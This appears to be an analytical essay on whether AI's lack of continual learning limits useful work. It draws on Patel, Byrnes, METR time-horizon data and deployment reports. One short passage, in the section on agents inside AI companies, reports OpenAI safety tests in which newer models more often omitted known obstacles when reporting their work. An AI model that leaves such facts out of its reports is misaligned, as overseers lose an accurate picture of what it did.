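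Models improved within a session. When Patel replaced a model's bad paragraphs with his own, it began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Claude Code often undid an improvement it had made with Patel because the summary left out the reason for it.

Patel concluded that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had told him that white-collar work would probably be automated within five years even without further progress.

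He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student written notes. He returned to the comparison in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. There he doubts that AIs can do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass written notes from one session to the next.

The saxophone comparison is weaker for a task like editing a transcript, because the notes can include fifty examples of exactly what the student has to produce. Playing the saxophone takes control of breath and fingers, which is hard to describe in words. In his reply to Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the teacher can send in the same student in the same state as often as he likes, and can give her tools as well as notes.

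Patel's difficulties may also have come from a feature missing in the available products rather than from a limit of the models. In a reply to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve these particular tasks, but that no company offered this as an easy feature. Neither he nor Mowshowitz tested his suggestion on Patel's transcripts, so the question is open. Patel's account is also only one person's experience with the models of mid-2025.

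### What developers' spending suggests

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes an argument that depends less on his own experience. Developers pay an industry to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

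Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher said that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody would pay for a separate training run for every small task in every laboratory. A human assistant can learn the task from a colleague's explanation.

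One objection is that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, which weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. A developer whose models were excellent learners might still teach them Excel in advance, so spending on such training is weak evidence of how well models will learn on the job. The objection does not apply to the macrophage example, because the skill is useful to only one laboratory.

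Another explanation for the limited use of AI is that firms adopt any new technology slowly. Patel calls this "cope." He cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, and adds that AI workers would be easier to take on than people because they could read all of a firm's messages in minutes. But firms have long hired people and know roughly what to expect of them, so slow adoption could still be part of the explanation.

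### Who agrees, and when they expect a solution

*Are we in a continual learning overhang* reports that researchers often rank continual learning first among the capabilities still missing for AGI. They disagree about how hard it will be to achieve.

Khoja and Hiscott sort future advances into routine engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the transformer. They think storage needs a standard breakthrough and routine engineering will probably fix everything else. So when they call storage a bottleneck, they mostly mean that it will take longest to solve, not that it limits useful work today. They also report that in August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named memory as a key missing capability.

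According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now back in an "age of research," which implies a need for new ideas, though not only about memory.

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, also sees several gaps. A summary of his October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), lists continual learning alongside the ability to work with several kinds of input, such as images and sound. Transformer reports that he thinks continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away.

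Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes the strongest position. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and that the world is too complex for any agent to learn in advance. He also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he helped develop. He co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a commercial interest in this view, just as Anthropic has in the view that its current methods are nearly enough.

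These are the forecasts with dates:

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | By January 2026 | Someone solves continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 | 50% chance of flexible learning during use by the end of 2028 |
| Adam Khoja | October 2025 | 50% chance of a public model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030 |
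| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it learns any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away |

Khoja's forecast requires a solution to the memory problem, because a model with full marks on everything else would still need more than half of the ten storage points to pass 95%. Douglas's prediction looked doubtful by late October 2026, when no leading developer was known to have released a model that makes lasting changes to its weights while in use. He might reasonably reply that a satisfying solution doesn't have to involve changing the weights.

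### Can AI do without human-like learning?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks Patel is wrong to want models to resemble people. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares AI developers to engineers trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible, who are no longer trying to build a bird. He predicts that larger systems with more context and better memory features will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. He also considers today's models AGI already, so he rejects the claim that general intelligence requires continual learning.

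Lambert quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. The obvious answer is that learning lasts, whereas a model that adapts perfectly to a task on Monday may have to adapt to it again on Tuesday.

Others also look to context, as Lambert does. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* presents very long contexts as one possible route to continual learning, which the researchers think models will probably need to be truly useful economically. They estimate that context lengths grow 30-fold a year, but the largest advertised windows haven't kept up that pace.

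In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers his opponents' argument that a long enough context window might do the same job as learning. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth her salary, so a window that held those six months might be enough. His main reply is that a store of everything that ever happened can't keep growing with every user. He adds that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. He also thinks it wasteful that developers use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users without the models learning from it, and he compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship.

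Amodei has said that continual learning may turn out to be "not as difficult as it seems." This doesn't contradict Patel's claim about its importance, because the main limit on AI could also be nearly solved. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* offers some support for Amodei's optimism, arguing that large, broadly trained models suffer much less interference between old and new knowledge than the small networks in which researchers first studied forgetting.

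Mowshowitz disputes the economic claim. Transformer quotes him as saying that models would still have "a transformational impact" if they stayed at their current level. He expects firms to rebuild their work around what models do well instead of waiting for one that fits a human job. He adds that employers spend years training some employees but have put far less effort into adapting a model. They have little reason to do more, because the next version may make that work unnecessary.

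The deepest disagreement is about whether AI systems that lack continual learning could work out how to achieve it. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to become superhuman programmers first and then speed up research so much that flexible learning arrives within the year. Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns from experience as efficiently as the best people do. Patel finds this very implausible. People have been looking for the algorithm behind human-like learning for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn will find it. But people often design machines that can do things people can't, such as fly. The more important question is whether the research takes so long, and produces so many new ideas, that a researcher has to learn as she goes.

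### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Byrnes argues that a model with fixed weights cannot do some kinds of learning, however long its context. He notes in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that models learn mostly by imitating what people write. As a person learns over several months, her brain changes, which changes what she writes. To imitate her, a model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only the temporary activity in its network, which Byrnes considers impossible.

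He illustrates the point with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer trains a model on text that contains no linear algebra, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes is confident that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Nearly every sentence in such a book explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of others, so a reader who knows none of these ideas can't make sense of any of them.

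This is because a transformer produces each token in a single pass through its layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the model has to build each idea from scratch, it may run out of layers before it reaches the last one. For the next token, it starts again at the first layer with the same weights. After three weeks with the same textbook, a student understands sentences that meant nothing to her at first, because her brain has changed.

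A commenter objected that a model can write its conclusions down. Once it has worked out that a matrix transforms one list of numbers into another, it can say so in plain words, which its early layers can then use. Writing therefore removes the limit on the number of steps, but the result of each step has to be passed on as tokens. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the thousands of numbers that pass between layers.

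Byrnes replied that these explanations only add more text to the textbook. He argued that if no textbook could teach the model eigenvectors in a single pass, adding the model's own notes wouldn't help. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, even if inefficiently. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as all of linear algebra, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs.

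Nobody has run the experiment, though results from ARC-AGI-3 give the objection some support. With its weights fixed, Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games, and it did much better when it could still see its earlier reasoning. But the rules of a puzzle game probably don't build on one another nearly as deeply as the concepts of linear algebra do, so Byrnes could still be right about linear algebra.

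Byrnes also doesn't rule out a system in which a program collects new data and keeps retraining the model. In that case, he says, the learning would come from the program and not from imitation. Another commenter pointed to networks that turn a document directly into a LoRA adapter. Byrnes doubts that these amount to real continual learning, but even if they do, they change the weights and so don't refute his argument.

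### Is a mind like an engine?

Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a whole system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. This can't be literally true, because GPT-5 scored zero for storage and would therefore be useless. The plain average behind the AGI score has the opposite fault, because it lets any strength make up for any weakness.

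A two-day job, such as checking a quarter's invoices against the contracts, comes to about 176,000 tokens at the rate estimated earlier for an office worker. That fits easily in a million-token context window. A perfect score for long-term memory storage would not change the result, because the window already does everything on this job that long-term memory would do for a person.

Six months of the same worker's reading, talking and writing won't fit in a model's context window. Even so, a strong start can make up for a lack of learning for a surprisingly long time. Suppose a manager at first sends back 30% of a new employee's work. That share falls steadily to 5% by her 60th working day and stays there. A model that never learns does the same amount of work each day, and the manager always sends back 12% of it.

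The employee has the better day from day 44 onwards. But her early mistakes count too, and she doesn't catch up in total until about day 107, some five months into the job. If a new version of the model lowers its rate to 8%, she needs about 250 working days, or roughly a year. At 5% or below, she never catches up. (All these figures are invented.)

This supports Lambert, since developers release new versions every few months. However, it assumes that a new version makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Better training can reduce mistakes that come from a lack of general skill, but others come from missing information about what this manager likes, and training a new version elsewhere doesn't supply that information. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly distinguishes having the right information, which saved notes can provide, from becoming more intelligent, which has to wait for the next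 generation of models.

Notes and new versions together can therefore deal with most mistakes. The exceptions are mistakes that depend on local knowledge nobody can put into notes or examples, or on new ideas so closely connected that the model can't understand the notes. The engine analogy holds for these exceptions, because better reasoning or a longer context won't make up for the lack of continual learning. A two-day job requires little of this knowledge, but a video editor's job may depend largely on it by the sixth month, which is probably why Patel finds the limit so obvious.

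### Other candidates for the main limit

Memory is the main limit only if fixing it would help more than fixing anything else. In 2025, Greenblatt thought that something other than learning on the job limited AI on most useful tasks. In programming, for example, models still couldn't match what people did in three hours, usually because they were bad at working independently or got confused. Models have since taken on much longer tasks, so the comparison is out of date, but such failures would still have nothing to do with memory.

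Perception was another weakness in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, while people scored 88.9%. The best models did barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. On a visual intelligence test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text, which suggests that their trouble was with seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. GPT-4o had scored 43.8% on the same part of SPACE a year earlier, and Khoja and Hiscott expect routine engineering to close the gap. Poor perception may therefore limit what AI can do in many jobs today without delaying AGI for long.

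In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might master everything people turn into a benchmark without generalising beyond it, and that continual learning might remain unsolved. He thought this combination unlikely. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, agreed with him and emphasised judgement. He thought models are held back wherever their judgement is worse than a person's or they can't check their own work well enough, which is why a model that writes far more code than a programmer doesn't make her a hundred times more productive.

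Checking its own work can make a model much more reliable on long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it caught and corrected half of its mistakes, that figure would rise to 61%, even if it remembered nothing from one job to the next.

Sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example, is harder to separate from continual learning. Patel allows that models may be a million times less sample-efficient than people in training. Developers make up for this with huge numbers of attempts, which works only if a task is what he calls "grindable." A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem at once, each in its own identical copy of the software. They can't all practice on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. An election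 can't be rerun to find out which speech won it.

This suggests that letting a model update its weights on the job wouldn't be enough. A video editor who gets ten corrections a week has 260 after six months. A system that needed even a thousand times as many to learn the same lessons would need 500 years at that rate. By mid-2026, Patel was presenting sample efficiency as the underlying problem, a more precise claim than his June 2025 one.

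Learning also depends on judgement. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. If a system can't tell good work from bad, a better memory will preserve its mistakes along with its successes. Models also rely on human engineers to decide what they should learn and when, according to a 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, as described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. The three researchers propose a separate controller that would make these decisions and combine learning by watching with learning by doing.

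### How much would continual learning add?

Patel expects enormous gains if someone fully solves continual learning. People learn one job at a time, but copies of a model could do every job in the economy and combine what they learned. He wrote in June 2025 that such a system might quickly become superintelligent even if its algorithms didn't improve further.

He has since been less consistent about how the gains would arrive. In December 2025, he expected gradual progress and no runaway advantage for the first company to succeed, because rivals would copy the method and the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others hadn't. In August 2026, he predicted accelerating returns to being ahead, since the best model would attract the most users and learn the most from them. The two views are partly compatible, because even if the millionth consultant adds little to the shared model,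 a customer that has spent months teaching its own copy won't want to start again with another company's model.

The gains also depend on how much computing power learning takes. Greenblatt notes that if efficient learning takes a great deal, superintelligence might not follow so quickly. Running the resulting models could also take a lot of computing power. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 makes full use of its hardware only when it is producing more than 2,400 responses at once. A large company might generate that much work for its own version, but a person with a private set of weights could need more than a hundred times as much computing power for each response, unless the new knowledge fitted into a small adapter.

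## What progress and deployment since 2025 show about the limit

If the lack of long-term memory is the main limit on useful work, models should keep improving on short tasks but level off on long ones. An agent should be about as useful to a firm after six months as it was in the first week, unless somebody replaces the model. And firms should get little value from AI in jobs where people improve mainly through experience.

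Other weaknesses, such as poor judgement, could produce the same pattern. For each result, then, it matters whether a perfect memory would have helped.

### Longer tasks and no ceiling so far

The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each task six times and fits a curve that has this form:

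chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks and 2 hours 17 minutes on the earlier set. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. If the two horizons were exactly 16 and 4 hours, *b* would be 1, and the model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks.

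These horizon estimates aren't exact. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), suggests that a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than the horizons themselves, unless METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

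The growth also occurred above the range where gains come easily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for models, so a model's time horizon can rise through that range with little real progress, but GPT-5 was already well past it.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

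### Where a memory limit should appear

METR's tasks don't require any experience of the workplace. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and every run starts afresh. The people whose times set the scale were also new to the work, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. The test therefore compares a model to people who also have no history with the workplace.

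Long tasks require a record of what happened earlier in the task. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A context window can hold that record, with compaction if necessary.

The memory claim also doesn't imply that models should struggle with 16-hour tasks, since by the earlier estimate a million-token window holds a little over two weeks of office work. If horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, they will pass two work weeks around March 2027. The estimate is rough, but a slowdown at around that length would be better evidence for a memory limit than anything so far. Continued growth well beyond it would be evidence against one, provided that the tasks don't split into independent pieces. METR already excludes tasks that do, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't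 count as a thousand-hour task.

According to Naam, estimates suggest that an expert who does such work every day could be up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled programmers. A model that can complete a task that takes those programmers 16 hours might then match only 1.6 hours of the expert's work. But the expert may have gained much of that speed before joining the firm, in which case only part of it comes from learning on the job.

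### Agents inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI published data on what its researchers' agents did between January and July. An automated classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose at several task lengths, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at 4–8 hours.

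Better memory would have prevented some of these interventions, such as when the researcher reminded the agent of something she had told it the week before. It wouldn't have helped when she gave it new information or saw that it was pursuing a pointless result. OpenAI doesn't report these cases separately, so the share due to poor memory is unclear.

OpenAI released several new models in those months, and its researchers had more practice at giving instructions, so the rising success rates don't show that agents learned on the job either.

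OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure, where local knowledge should matter because a model can't have learned about it from public text. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours on this, and one team has stopped holding them. Presumably an agent can read the code and error messages, so it doesn't need to remember earlier faults. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that written records, where they exist, can replace a good deal of experience.

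Researchers also use these agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output, and people set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

Agents can lose information by failing to record it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI safety tests in which both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If an agent also leaves those obstacles out of its notes, it will run into them again in the next session.

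The boldest claim for the usefulness of current systems is that they are speeding up Anthropic's research, which METR assesses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

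Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

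If METR is even roughly right, AI can be extremely valuable without lasting learning. But Anthropic's staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions are less important. A researcher who has worked on a project for a year remembers what the model doesn't, so their success together is weak evidence of how well the model would do alone.

### How much of the gap could memory explain?

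Naam argues that AI does far worse on real work than on benchmarks. From data published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Those estimates are extrapolated from general capability scores, so the ratios are rough.

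The expert's experience could account for part of the gap. A task that takes an experienced researcher 16 minutes might take someone without that experience up to 160. Even if experience accounts for the full factor of ten, a factor of about three remains at OpenAI and four at Google. METR offers two possible explanations for the rest. In its studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

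Freelance work also helps separate the causes, since a human freelancer may know nothing about a new client either. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a test by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety with projects in product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of its projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 0.8%. Remembering earlier clients could hardly have made the other 97.5% of Manus's projects acceptable. These systems are more than a year old, so the test is better evidence of why agents failed than of how often they fail today.

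GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark from the same period, covers 44 occupations and fits the memory claim better. Experts compared work by models and people without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance in nearly all sectors. Models did well when the prompt contained everything they needed. They seemed to do less well in occupations that require building connections slowly, working out what a client really wants or making judgement calls. Building connections slowly clearly depends on memory, but a model with a complete record of every client meeting could still misread what the client wants.

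METR also tested models' judgement in its update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. In a second task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

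Missing memory probably doesn't explain the philosophy result, because judging an argument requires no knowledge of a particular workplace. Test design is harder to classify, because METR's staff have seen many tests succeed or fail, and some of what looks like good judgement may be accumulated experience. METR could check this by giving a model notes on those past tests and seeing whether its designs improved.

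Epoch AI has tried six models on its own staff's work. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general capability index. Part of the reason could be that the models lack an employee's experience of how the organisation works and what its readers expect, but poor judgement would produce the same result.

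### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these results shows how the same agent would have done with a better memory. An employer could test this by giving three copies of one agent, with fixed weights, the same real work for three months. One copy would lose its notes every night, another would keep them, and a third would keep them and also get a briefing from a colleague before each job on everything relevant that had happened so far. New employees would do comparable work over the same period.

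Suppose that in the third month the copies finish 40%, 48% and 60% of their jobs without help, and the employees finish 85%. (These figures are invented.) Notes would add 8 percentage points, and better recall of past events could add another 12. The remaining 25-point gap with the employees would have other causes.

Those causes could still include a lack of learning. A briefing can't supply a skill that nobody can put into words, such as the video editor's sense of timing. To measure how much this matters, the employer would need a fourth copy that updates its weights from its own work. It would also help to record whether each intervention repeated information the agent had already received. If most did, memory would be the obvious thing to improve.

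### Useful work and general intelligence

Even if we knew exactly how useful a system that can't keep learning could be, we still wouldn't know whether it is generally intelligent. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the lights and knob, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. It can evidently learn something unfamiliar and use it immediately.

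Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he notes that this leaves out most actual jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues use a definition that also requires long-term storage, so a model that keeps nothing between sessions can't fully meet it.

Mollick also told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming public construction projects, and read agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. The model started the business in one session, but running it for a year would show whether the model could learn which issues customers paid for.
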